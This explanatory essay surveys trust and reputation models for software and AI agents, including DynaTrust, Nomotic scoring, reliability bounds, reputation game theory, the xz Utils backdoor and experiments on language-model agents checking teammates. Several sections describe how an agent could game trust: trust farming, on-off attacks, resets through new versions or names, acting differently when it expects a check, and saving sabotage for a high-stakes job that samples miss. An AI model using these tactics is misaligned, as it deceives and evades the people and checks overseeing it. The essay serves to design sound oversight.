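Without the scoring rule's other adjustments, an agent that commits a violation one time in ten gains 0.09 and loses 0.05 over every ten actions, so its score climbs from 0.5 to the maximum of 1 in about 125 actions. Gains and losses balance at one violation in every six actions, so an agent with a lower violation rate eventually reaches the maximum and one with a higher rate falls to the minimum. An agent with a 1% violation rate reaches the maximum in about 50 actions and one with a 15% rate in about 500, after which the score no longer distinguishes them.

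The five-to-one ratio is much more lenient than the plain Beta rule for a trusted agent. Five successes repair a violation at any level of trust, whereas under the Beta rule an agent with a trust score of 0.955 needs 21.

The asymmetry can only slow trust farming, although Nomotic says it prevents it. In trust farming, an agent quickly performs many low-risk actions to earn trust for one high-risk action. By default, every success raises trust by the same step, however trivial the action, so a new agent can pass 0.7 after 21 trivial successes. Above 0.7, the system approves certain borderline actions.

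The other adjustments make the product stricter. A significant departure from the agent's established behaviour triggers a severe drift alert, which lowers trust by a further 0.05. If every violation also set off such an alert, the agent in the example would lose 0.10 and gain 0.09 in every ten actions, so its trust would slowly fall. The system also treats an agent whose score has been declining for 50 actions and is now 0.6 more cautiously than one that is steady at 0.55.

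### A penalty factor in practice

*DynaTrust*, a defence against agents that turn malicious after a period of good behaviour, adds a penalty factor, Ψ, and a weight for task importance to the Beta rule. A safe action adds the weight to the success count, and an unsafe action adds the weight times Ψ to the failure count. The weight is at least 1 and rises for critical tasks, so an agent cannot offset failures on critical tasks with an equal number of successes on trivial ones.

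The paper specifies only that the penalty factor Ψ is much greater than 1, so nobody can calculate where an honest agent's score would settle. An agent is charged with a failure when the language models that screen each instruction flag it, and in the experiments they flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. If failures made up that share of an honest agent's record, its score would settle at 0.82 with a penalty factor of 10. The score would fall below the suggested isolation threshold of 0.3 only with a factor above 104.

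In tests on programming tasks, the full system blocked 92.4% of malicious actions, while AgentShield, an existing defence, blocked 48.7%. A zero-tolerance policy is a more useful comparison for judging the penalty, because it isolates an agent after any failed check, as a very large penalty factor would.

| Policy | Malicious actions blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
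| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero tolerance | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| *DynaTrust* | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Tolerating some failures let slightly more attacks through but saved nearly a fifth of the legitimate work. Most of the protection came from screening instructions and having trusted agents vote on doubtful ones. When the researchers removed only the trust updates, the system still blocked an average of about 80% of malicious actions across the 20 combinations of model and agent software they tested. Updating trust raised that figure by 12 percentage points and cut the share of harmless tasks flagged from 6.6% to 2.4%.

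*DynaTrust* claims that a single clear violation can make trust collapse, but its own example shows a slower decline. An agent that mixed attacks with good work recovered some trust after each attack and fell below 0.3 only on turn 69. The system then replaced it with a copy that had the same role, an empty memory and a clean record. The copy's trust score reached about 0.95 almost at once. This replacement makes sense if the fault lay in the old agent's memory. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the copy still has it despite the high trust score.

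### Two layers and a ceiling

A single score has to represent both how a partner behaves now and what it did in the past. Pant and Yu keep two numbers, trust and reputation damage, and update both in every period. Their typical settings give

gain in trust = 0.10 × signal × (1 − trust) × (1 − damage)

loss of trust = 0.30 × signal × trust

The signal runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the partner's conduct was above or below what the observer expected. The loss of trust is larger if the observer depends heavily on the partner. A violation also increases the damage by as much as 0.60. The remaining damage fades by 3% each period, so about half is left after 23 periods and a third after 36.

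For a partner with a trust score of 0.9 and no damage, a good period raises trust by at most 0.01, while a full violation lowers it by 0.27. That is a ratio of 27 to 1. The ratio matches the three-to-one ratio of the learning rates only at a trust score of 0.5. After the violation, trust is 0.63 and damage is 0.60. With full cooperation, trust returns to 0.9 after 23 periods, compared with 13 if there were no damage.

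Pant and Yu call 1 − damage a trust ceiling and say that damaged relationships cannot return to their original state. In their equations, though, this term only slows gains in trust. Damage fades whenever the partner cooperates, and trust keeps rising towards 1. A follow-up, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026), adds a maximum level of trust and a setting for how strongly damage lowers the ceiling. It also says that high damage prevents trust from rebuilding even under sustained cooperation, but this can hold only until the damage fades.

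The recovery figures in the 2025 paper conflict with one another.

| What the figure describes | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Maximum after a severe violation | 54% of earlier trust |
| Median after 35 periods of cooperation | 111% of earlier trust |
| Lowest of all settings after 35 periods | 79% of earlier trust |
| Slow recoveries after 100 periods | 60–80% of earlier trust |
| Renault–Nissan case after 23 periods | Trust of 0.45, from 0.95–1.0 |

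A maximum of 54% contradicts a minimum of 79% unless the two figures describe different kinds of violation. A recovery of 111% is possible if trust was still growing when the violation happened, but then it measures growth as well as repair. The figures for 100 periods are hard to reproduce because, with the typical settings, the equations raise trust above 0.99 within that time, even from zero trust and complete damage, as long as the partner cooperates clearly in every period.

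Pant and Yu simulated trust between Renault and Nissan from 1999 to 2025, including the crisis after the arrest of their joint leader, Carlos Ghosn, in 2018. Their trust figure of 0.45 does follow from the equations, which give about 0.47 after 23 periods when started from the post-crisis trust of 0.15 and damage of 0.95. But the simulated trust is still rising at that point and would pass 0.9 after about 55 periods, so the 0.45 reflects how recently the crisis happened and is no evidence of a ceiling. Nobody measured the companies' actual trust, so the simulation cannot show that it followed this curve.

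The 78,125 combinations of settings tested in the paper also do not confirm the three-to-one ratio. The researchers chose five gain rates centred on 0.10 and five loss rates centred on 0.30, which guaranteed a median ratio of 3.

In the model, several small violations together do about twice as much damage to trust as one large violation of the same total size. This fits the signal curve, which flattens out for large deviations. A breach three units below expectations gives a signal of 0.995, while three breaches of one unit give 0.76 each, or 2.28 in total. The result depends on the choice of curve. This curve suits a partner that is a little late every week, but it makes a catastrophic breach count hardly more than a serious one.

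### Forgetting

An observer can also gradually reduce the weight of old evidence. Before recording a new outcome, it multiplies its tallies of successes and failures by a forgetting factor γ, such as 0.95. An outcome from ten jobs ago then has 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original weight. The total weight never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so a long record counts for about as much as 20 new outcomes when γ is 0.95, and 100 when γ is 0.99.

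The table compares three observers that each begin with a long clean record, using the plain Beta rule and the same costs as before.

| Forgetting factor | Memory | Trust after the clean record | Failures in a row before checking is cheaper | Jobs until a failure loses 90% of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | All 1,000 jobs | 0.999 | 91 | Never |
| 0.99 | 100 jobs | 0.990 | 8 | 230 |
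| 0.95 | 20 jobs | 0.955 | 1 | 45 |

An observer that forgets nothing would watch a partner fail 91 times in a row before it started checking. An observer with a short memory starts checking sooner and also regains trust sooner. With a penalty factor of 10, a failure leads to 47 checked jobs at a forgetting factor of 0.95, compared with 100 for an observer that forgets nothing and had seen 20 successes before the failure.

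But the observer with the short memory has less information about its partner. The observer's trust can never rise above 0.955, however well the partner behaves, so forgetting puts a real ceiling on trust, unlike the one in Pant and Yu's equations. A partner with a 2% error rate will usually look perfect over its last 20 jobs. And if a partner betrays the observer, the observer's trust in it will recover quickly.

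No single forgetting factor suits every partner, and *A Biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that forgetting at a fixed rate works badly when behaviour changes at varying speeds and times. In the model it proposes, each provider assesses its own performance and classifies itself as bad when that performance falls below a threshold. This can catch a decline immediately, but only if providers are honest about their performance, as the paper assumes.

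Some systems change trust scores over time even without new interactions. Under Nomotic's default rule, an idle agent's trust moves back towards 0.5 by 0.01 per hour, so a score of 0.8 returns to neutral in about 30 hours. If scores below 0.5 rise at the same rate, an agent at 0.25, which needs human approval for every action, could escape that restriction by staying idle for five hours. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) scores add-ons for agents. The trust score of an unmaintained add-on decays exponentially, so neglect can only lower it. This makes sense for software, because unmaintained code accumulates unfixed faults, but an idle agent may be as reliable as before.

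### Alternating between good and bad behaviour

A partner that understands how trust is updated can exploit recovery. It behaves well until the observer stops checking, fails once when failing benefits it, and then behaves well again. Researchers call this an on–off attack, and reputation systems are known to be vulnerable to it. The same pattern can also arise without any plan. *A Biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of devices in mobile networks, which may switch at any time between forwarding other devices' data and dropping it.

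Suppose the debugging agent uses a forgetting factor of 0.95 and checks only when its trust falls below 0.917. Without a penalty, a cheating cleanup agent can fail one job in 16 indefinitely, and the debugging agent will not check any of the jobs it fails. A penalty factor of 10 reduces this to one job in 50, which supports the deterrence argument. But the honest cleanup agent also fails one job in 50, so a penalty large enough to stop the cheating altogether would also mean never relying on the honest agent.

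Explicit forgiveness is even easier to exploit. *A Biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* describes an energy-trading scheme in which a defaulter may regain trust after cooperating three times in a row. A trader who knows this could cheat on every fourth trade.

It helps if the observer keeps both a short and a long memory of a partner's behaviour, because the long one still holds earlier betrayals after they have faded from the short one. Pant and Yu's damage score works this way. The observer can also check some jobs at random even when trust is high, so that the partner cannot predict when a failure will go unnoticed.

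### New versions and new names

Every rule so far assumes that the agent being judged is the same one that earned the record. A new model version breaks that assumption, and the provider may not announce it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* therefore suggests putting an expiry date on evidence, so that an agent that has changed unnoticed cannot benefit from old results indefinitely. It also suggests sending the agent test tasks to which the caller already knows the answers.

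Discarding the whole record after each update makes trust slow to recover. The cleanup agent's score would fall from 0.955 to 0.5, and it would need ten checked successes before the debugging agent could rely on it again. If updates come every ten jobs, it would never regain that trust. Keeping part of the evidence shortens the recovery. For example, counting the 20 old successes as five gives a score of 6/7 = 0.857, and the cleanup agent then needs only five more successes.

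A reset also erases failures. An agent at 0.2 would rise to 0.5 after each update, so the provider of a bad agent has a reason to announce new versions often. The observer can prevent this by keeping a low score unchanged after an update until new results justify raising it.

Taking a new name has the same effect as a reset, and the partner decides when to do it. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick find that a good deal of cooperation can survive in communities where people can easily change names, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members for a while.

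In the running example, an agent that has just failed faces 100 checked jobs under a penalty factor of 10. If it returns under a new name, it faces only the 10 that any newcomer does, so the threat of 100 deters it no more than 10 would. To restore the full deterrent, the debugging agent would have to check every newcomer's first 100 jobs, and honest newcomers would bear most of that burden.

Distrusting newcomers wastes some chances to cooperate, but this waste is hard to avoid. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than the one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment until they earn trust. The theorem covers a large population whose members meet at random, live for a limited time, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. It is relevant to open registries where anyone can list an agent, but it does not apply to a team whose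 operator assigns the names.

In Cabral and Hortaçsu's (2004) model of eBay, sellers with worse records are more likely to leave and possibly return under a new identity, and their data were broadly consistent with this. Better sellers gained more from collecting favourable ratings as buyers before they sold much. Software agents could similarly build trust through one kind of work and use it in another. An observer can guard against this by keeping a separate score for each kind of work, so that a record of harmless file listings does not allow an agent to delete files unchecked.

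Systems can also discourage participants from repeatedly changing identifiers by charging for them or having each participant commit to a single one, according to *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's work. A fee also keeps out honest newcomers who cannot afford it. A commitment avoids the fee, but some authority has to make sure that each participant gets only one identifier.

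## What consistent behaviour proves

A partner that never fails is never penalised, so the observer's trust in it only rises. Suppose the cleanup agent has done 100 jobs without a fault, and the debugging agent concludes that it can stop checking the cleanup agent's work. That conclusion depends on four assumptions: the record is accurate, the same process will do the future jobs, those jobs and their stakes will resemble the past ones, and the cleanup agent had real chances to fail in the past jobs. Even if all four hold, 100 clean jobs support a weaker claim than the trust score of 0.99 suggests.

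### The 3/n bound

If an agent fails each job with probability p, independently of its other jobs, its chance of completing n jobs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 3% and 100 jobs, the chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. An agent that fails 3% of the time or more would therefore rarely complete 100 jobs without a failure, so if an agent does, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3%. In general, n jobs without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ and e⁻³ is about 5%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 jobs without a failure.

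| Clean jobs | Failure rate by the Beta rule | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Chance that the next 100 jobs are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 97% |

The last column is calculated with the Beta rule. After n clean jobs, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1), so after 100 clean jobs, the odds that the next 100 are clean are only about even. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same pattern with more cautious starting assumptions. Confidence grows with past successes and shrinks as the number of required future successes rises. When that number is very large, confidence falls to the probability that the software has no faults at all.

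With the figures used so far, the debugging agent would break even on average if it skipped the checks after ten clean jobs. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is low enough to skip them, it would need 35. The average is the right guide when losses are moderate and there are many jobs, but the 95% threshold matters more when one failure would be ruinous.

An agent that has failed can still be shown to meet a given success rate, but this takes more runs. According to *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, supporting a claim of 99% success at 95% confidence takes 297 runs with no failures, 472 with one, or 626 with two.

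*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that "confidence" has two radically different meanings. The 95% in the calculation above describes how rarely a bad agent would produce a clean record. The chance that this particular agent is bad is a different quantity, which also depends on how common bad agents were to begin with. If a team tries out 100 agents that all fail 3% of their jobs, about five of them will complete 100 jobs without a failure. A team that hires one of those five because of its clean record gets an agent no more reliable than the other 95.

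### Errors in the record, and errors that repeat

Only trials with a verified outcome count towards the bound. If the debugging agent checked 20 of the 100 jobs and recorded the rest as successes, n is 20 and the bound is 14%. If it checked all of them but its checks catch only 80% of faults, the bound rises from 3% to about 3.75%.

Sometimes the observer knows that something went wrong but not how to classify it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every way of classifying the failures and using the lowest result. In its example with two failures, the lowest result grew with the number of clean outcomes under one set of assumptions but stayed at zero under another, however long the record. This caution can make a doubtful record useless as evidence, so it may be better to find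 out what the two failures were.

A more awkward problem is that the observer can mistake consistency for correctness. Suppose the team tells the cleanup agent to delete temporary files older than 30 days, but the agent reads the limit as 30 hours on every job. The debugging agent compares the cleanup agent's report with the list of deleted files on 100 jobs, and the two match every time. It can say with 95% confidence that the report and the deletions disagree on fewer than 3% of jobs, but on nearly every job the cleanup agent has deleted files it should have kept.

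Language models can behave like this. In Şenol's dialogues, their answers grew more alike as accuracy fell. Asking the agent to repeat the job would not reveal the error, because it would misread the limit again. The observer needs to check the agent's answer against another source, such as the dates on the files.

One advantage of consistent errors is that a single good check exposes them. Once the debugging agent knows about the misreading, it can ask for 720 instead of 30 and get the right files deleted every time. An agent that deletes the wrong files at random on 10% of jobs is right far more often, but its partner can't prevent the errors by changing its requests.

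### Chances to fail

A success is informative only to the extent that a worse agent would have been more likely to fail. Suppose that on an easy job, such as emptying a folder of temporary files, a sound agent fails 0.1% of the time and a degraded one 0.5%. A success then multiplies the odds that the agent is degraded by 0.995 ÷ 0.999 = 0.996, which hardly changes them. On a hard job, where files that look temporary are mixed with files the tests need, a sound agent might fail 10% of the time and a degraded one 60%. A success then multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44, about the same effect as 200 successes on the easy job.

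A long record can therefore contain very little evidence about the jobs that matter. If 95 of the cleanup agent's 100 clean jobs were easy, it has only five successes on hard jobs, and the upper bound on its failure rate for those jobs is 45%.

Waiting for hard cases is slow, but the observer can create them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) deals with a hazard that cars rarely meet in traffic by re-enacting it 1,000 times on a test track, with conditions drawn at random for each run. If every run succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate for that hazard would be 0.3%. That bound would hold on the road only as far as the track resembles the road.

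Similar jobs provide less evidence than the same number of different jobs. Suppose the cleanup agent's 100 jobs were ten jobs done ten times each, and the agent either always succeeds at a given job or always fails. The 100 jobs then count as only ten trials, and the bound on the agent's failure rate is 26% instead of 3%.

Usually nobody knows how similar the jobs were in the ways that matter, and this doubt can make a longer clean record less reassuring. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares two assessors who see the same clean record. The first assumes the tests are independent and becomes more confident as clean tests accumulate. The second makes the most cautious assumptions compatible with some doubt about independence, and their confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero.

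A long run of clean tests can reduce confidence in an agent. For a rough calculation, suppose one agent fails one job in 10,000, independently, and another fails 10% of new kinds of job but has only been repeating the same job. After 100 jobs, the first has a 99% chance of a clean record and the second 90%, so a clean record slightly favours the better agent. After 20,000 jobs, the first has only a 14% chance of a clean record and the second still has 90%, so a clean record now favours the worse one. A record that is too good for the claimed failure rate suggests that the tests were not really separate.

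According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), clean tests can no longer undermine confidence if the system might have no faults at all, because that would also explain a very long clean record. The paper's example is a nuclear reactor's protection system that is simple enough to be faultless. The same assumption would be hard to defend for a language model.

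### The same agent under different conditions

A new model version makes an agent's old record less relevant, and it can do the same to the records of other parts of the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that in self-driving cars with a separate safety system, a change to the learned part of the software also changes which failures the safety system has to handle. An operator can avoid the problem by freezing the version.

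However, an unchanged program can still behave differently when conditions change, such as when supervision ends. Suppose the cleanup agent makes a mistake on 10% of its jobs, and a supervisor corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm. Only 1% of the finished work is faulty, but that rate measures the agent and supervisor together. Once the supervisor leaves, the rate will rise to 10%. A simple remedy in this case is to record the agent's mistakes before anyone corrects them.

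An agent that behaves differently when it expects a check is harder to assess. Even a perfect record under supervision may not show how it behaves unsupervised. The observer can let the agent work unsupervised and inspect a random sample of its jobs afterwards. If the agent does 1,000 jobs without being able to tell which 100 the observer will inspect, and all 100 are clean, the 3% bound also covers the other 900.

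Checking a random sample of an agent's jobs works well for detecting a steady rate of bad work, but poorly for detecting a single act of sabotage. If the agent sabotages one of 1,000 jobs, a sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including it. An agent that chooses when to fail can pick the job where it gains most from failing, and its record up to that point will be clean.

### When a reputation is worth less than a betrayal

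Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In his models, the other agent can communicate its reliability only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate information or useful services. At some point, it can also benefit from exploiting that reputation.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) works out how long such a reputation lasts. In its model, a chain store faces a series of potential competitors, one in each market. In any one market, a price war costs the store more than sharing would. In the last market, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share, and the competitor will enter. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the second-last market would deter nobody. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market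 in turn, so the store never fights.

A little doubt about the store's motives reverses the result. Suppose competitors think there is a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars. A competitor that enters a market gains half a unit if the store shares it and loses half a unit if the store fights. Competitors then stay out of every market except the last three, whether there are ten markets or 1,000. In general, the number of final rounds in which the reputation may fail does not depend on the length of the game, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

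A fight in the early markets doesn't change the 10% chance that the store enjoys fighting, because an ordinary store would fight there too. Fights become informative only near the end, when an ordinary store sometimes gives in. In the third-to-last market, an ordinary store fights one time in three, so a fight there raises the chance that the store enjoys fighting from 10% to 25%.

A dishonest agent doing honest work gives up an immediate gain to look like a different kind of agent, and while it does so, observers cannot tell it from an honest one by its conduct. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, add that past conduct is a guide to the future only if observers are unsure about the agent's motives or rules of behaviour. In their model, a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often, and the owner stops building it as the end of the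 game approaches.

The stakes matter as much as the number of rounds. Suppose a self-interested cleanup agent earns 1 unit for each honest job. It can gain 12 units by cheating on a job, but it will then never work for the team again. After each job, the team has a 10% chance of disbanding anyway. The agent expects at most 21 jobs. On the last one, it will handle the customer release, where cheating might be worth 12 or 120 units.

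| Gain from cheating on job 21 | Cheat on job 1 | Cheat on job 2 | Behave for 20 jobs, then cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 |
| 120 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 23.4 |

If every job is worth the same, the agent does best to cheat at once, so one clean job is enough to rule out such an agent. If the last job is worth ten times as much as the others, the agent behaves well for 20 jobs before cheating, which gives it a cleaner record and makes the eventual betrayal more harmful.

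Suppose an honest partner never fails, and the debugging agent initially thought there was a 20% chance that its partner was self-interested. After 20 clean jobs, its estimate is still 20%, because both kinds of partner would have behaved well. If cheating on the release would also lose the team 120 units, the expected loss without a check is 24 units. The Beta rule estimates a failure rate of 4.5%, which gives an expected loss of only 5.5 units. An observer using that rule would skip a thorough check that used 10 units.

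Raising the stakes gradually can make the record more informative. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser and a decision-maker who may be secretly biased. When the potential conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both is to start with small decisions and raise the stakes at a rate that leaves a biased decision-maker indifferent between pretending to be unbiased and acting on the bias. At each step there is some chance that the bias shows, so a step without a betrayal is evidence against it. In the cleanup agent's case, the stakes jump once, at the end, so a cheat has no reason to reveal itself earlier.

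These models describe agents that plan ahead and value future work. As *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) notes, the classic result on patient players requires a player that expects to play very many rounds. A software agent that its operator starts for one task and then deletes has no future rounds to expect. The models also show that a tally can be unsuitable even for long relationships. Pei's *Trust and betrayals* studies a patient player that gains from betraying people who trust it. Whenever such a player comes close to its best possible payoff, its behaviour depends on the history, so the Beta rule has no fixed failure rate to estimate.

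### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began to help, and in 2024 Tan published two releases with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how Tan's role grew.

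| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Tan sends a first patch, a harmless settings file |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a first change from Tan |
| June 2022 | Collin calls Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" |
| December 2022 | Tan adds changes to the project directly |
| March 2023 | Tan builds and publishes a release |
| January 2024 | Tan moves the project's website to a service Tan controls |
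| February 2024 | Tan publishes the first release with the backdoor |

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates Tan's first release to December 2022. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as a co-maintainer, could add code without anyone's approval.

The work that earned Tan this trust was largely genuine. After the attack, Collin reviewed Tan's changes one by one and marked nearly all of them as sound in his notes on Tukaani, the project's website. He found some ordinary mistakes, such as a memory leak and a copying error. The first change that prepared the backdoor dates from January 2024, and Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious changes, all in that year. Most of Tan's legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025).

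The record accurately showed that Tan could write acceptable code, review other people's and keep at it for two years. But it was poor evidence of Tan's intentions, because a sincere volunteer and a patient attacker would both have done that work. Much of the work was also easy. Przymus and Durieux found that documentation and translations made up more of Tan's contribution than code did, and they suspect that Tan used automatic translation. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person, so that nobody earns trust for them, and they warn that language models could make this kind of credibility easier to build.

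Tan's record provided the least evidence about unsupervised work with high stakes. Collin had reviewed and often tidied up Tan's early changes. Tan later built release files that differed from the code others could inspect, and only the release files contained the part that activated the backdoor. Clean releases in 2023 were some evidence about such work, but an attacker waiting for a better moment would have published clean releases too.

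Tan's record earned the trust only with help from other accounts. In 2022, these accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin, who had written about having long-term mental health problems, to hand over control. According to the *Timeline*, they were probably fakes created for this purpose, though Przymus and Durieux found no direct link to Tan.

The timing of the attack may fit reputation theory. In early 2024, developers of another Linux component were planning a change that would have stopped the backdoor from reaching its targets. The *Timeline* reports one researcher's speculation that this hurried the attacker. If so, Tan betrayed the project when its trust was about to lose most of its value.

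A developer on a different project found the backdoor while investigating why logins were using too much processing power. Tan's trust record played no part in the discovery. The developer made the backdoor public on 29 March 2024, before it had spread beyond test versions of the main Linux systems.

Some developers no longer accept a contributor's good record as a substitute for reviewing their changes. Several participants in an industry meeting on software security said they assume that any change could be malicious, whoever sends it (*S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, 2025). Under that policy, trust would no longer reduce the work of checking, and Przymus and Durieux point out that too much scrutiny can drive away good volunteers. Review also takes time. Collin published the first draft of his notes in mid-April 2024 and the finished version at the end of May.

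Limiting the access an agent gains through a good record takes fewer resources. According to Collin's statement on Tukaani (2024), Tan never had access to the project's main website or to the copies of the code on the project's own server. When GitHub, which hosted the shared code, suspended both maintainers' accounts, Collin still had a copy that Tan could never change directly.

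## How language-model agents gain and lose trust in experiments

A programmer could use the rules described so far to build an observer that calculates trust. A language model usually has no such rule. It reads what its partners have done and chooses its next action, so experimenters have to infer its trust from its choices.

### A game in which checking costs a coin

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen built a survival game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows one part, which is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. Each round, an agent may pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it for itself. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody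 volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and the others score nothing.

One language model plays three of the agents. The fourth, D, is scripted to give wrong answers in certain games. The other agents aren't told about these errors, but they can discover one by solving D's puzzle and getting a different answer. They may also see a volunteer die, which shows only that some part of the password was wrong.

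Models differ widely in how much they check partners they know nothing about. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. The ordinary version keeps a running summary of past games. If it checked less than the memoryless version, Chen counted the difference as trust.

The samples were small. Each model played five sequences of games with a reliable D and ten sequences of 11 games for each pattern of errors. Its memoryless version played at least 50 separate games. The table shows how many checks the three agents made in total per game, excluding games in which D was wrong.

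| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models checked about 60% to 85% less when D was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini checked little to begin with, and it is unclear whether its smaller reduction was more than chance, because the paper reports it as statistically significant in the main text but not significant in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times a game even though D was right every time.

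Most of the drop in checking involved agents other than D. GPT-5.1's memoryless version aimed only 7% of its checks at D, or about 0.2 per game, so nearly all of the 2.4 checks that GPT-5.1 no longer made would have gone to the other agents. The puzzles are one- and two-digit sums, so those agents were presumably reliable too, and trusting them more was reasonable. But a model that had only learnt the routine of the game would show the same drop. Chen responds that checking depends on D's record. That holds for GPT-5.1, which checked almost three times as much if D had failed in the first game. Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game whether or not D had failed in the first game, and only errors in games 4 and 5 raised its average, to 2.9.

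The prices in the game give a rough idea of when checking is worthwhile. An agent with four coins loses all of them if it volunteers a wrong password, and a check costs one, so checking D's answer is worthwhile only if D has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Under the Beta rule, an observer's estimate of that chance falls to 25% after two correct games. If D is wrong in the first game, this takes five correct games after it. Chen found that the models' trust likewise recovered more slowly than it formed.

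### Whom the agents check after a failure

After D made a single error in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for the version without memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. Both models departed from their usual pattern, which is to check the puzzles in order, with D's last. The two Claude models still aimed about a quarter of their checks at D, the share it would get if they checked every agent equally. Opus made more checks than it did when D was reliable, so most of the extra checks went to agents that had made no mistake.

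Chen compares this with collective punishment, but it may also be a sensible response to not knowing who was at fault. If the only sign of trouble is a dead volunteer, any of the other three parts of the password could have been wrong. Checking everyone becomes wasteful once someone has solved D's puzzle and found the error there.

The difference between the models also shrinks with more evidence. When D was wrong in both of the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. The Claude models may single out a partner only after a second error.

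### Two errors together or apart

Chen claims that two errors in a row leave more suspicion than two errors several games apart. The evidence comes from the Claude models.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
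| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

Moving the second error from game 2 to game 5 hardly changed how much either model checked, but it changed whom they checked. For Sonnet, the share of checks aimed at D dropped from 57% to 24%. Opus fits the claim less well, because it singled out D more after errors in games 1 and 2 than after errors in games 1 and 5, but less after errors in games 4 and 5, which were also back to back.

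The averages make the effect look larger than it is for Opus. Its 37% is an average over nine games, three of which came before the second error. If Opus aimed 25% of its checks at D in those three, as it did after a single error, it aimed about 43% at D in the other six, which reduces the gap by more than a third. The same correction makes no difference for Sonnet. Chen ran only ten sequences for each pattern and gives no margin of error for these comparisons.

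Chen attributes the effect to how the models remember. They keep a short written summary, and two adjacent errors fit the story that D is unreliable better than two scattered ones do. On this account the effect is a bias, because both patterns contain the same number of errors and the last error in the scattered pattern is more recent. An observer that only counts outcomes, as in the Beta rule, would end up with the same trust in both cases.

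But an observer that allows for change should care about the order. Suppose D has a 5% chance of error in each game when it is sound and a 50% chance when it is faulty. It has a 10% chance of starting out faulty and a 5% chance of switching condition after each game. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that D is faulty.

| Games in which D was wrong | Just after the second error | Before game 9 |
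|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 87% | 17% |
| 4 and 5 | 87% | 46% |
| 1 and 5 | 69% | 28% |

A cluster of errors is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with D now, so a sharp response is reasonable, but a long one is not. By game 9, the observer has less reason to suspect D if both errors came at the very start than if either came later.

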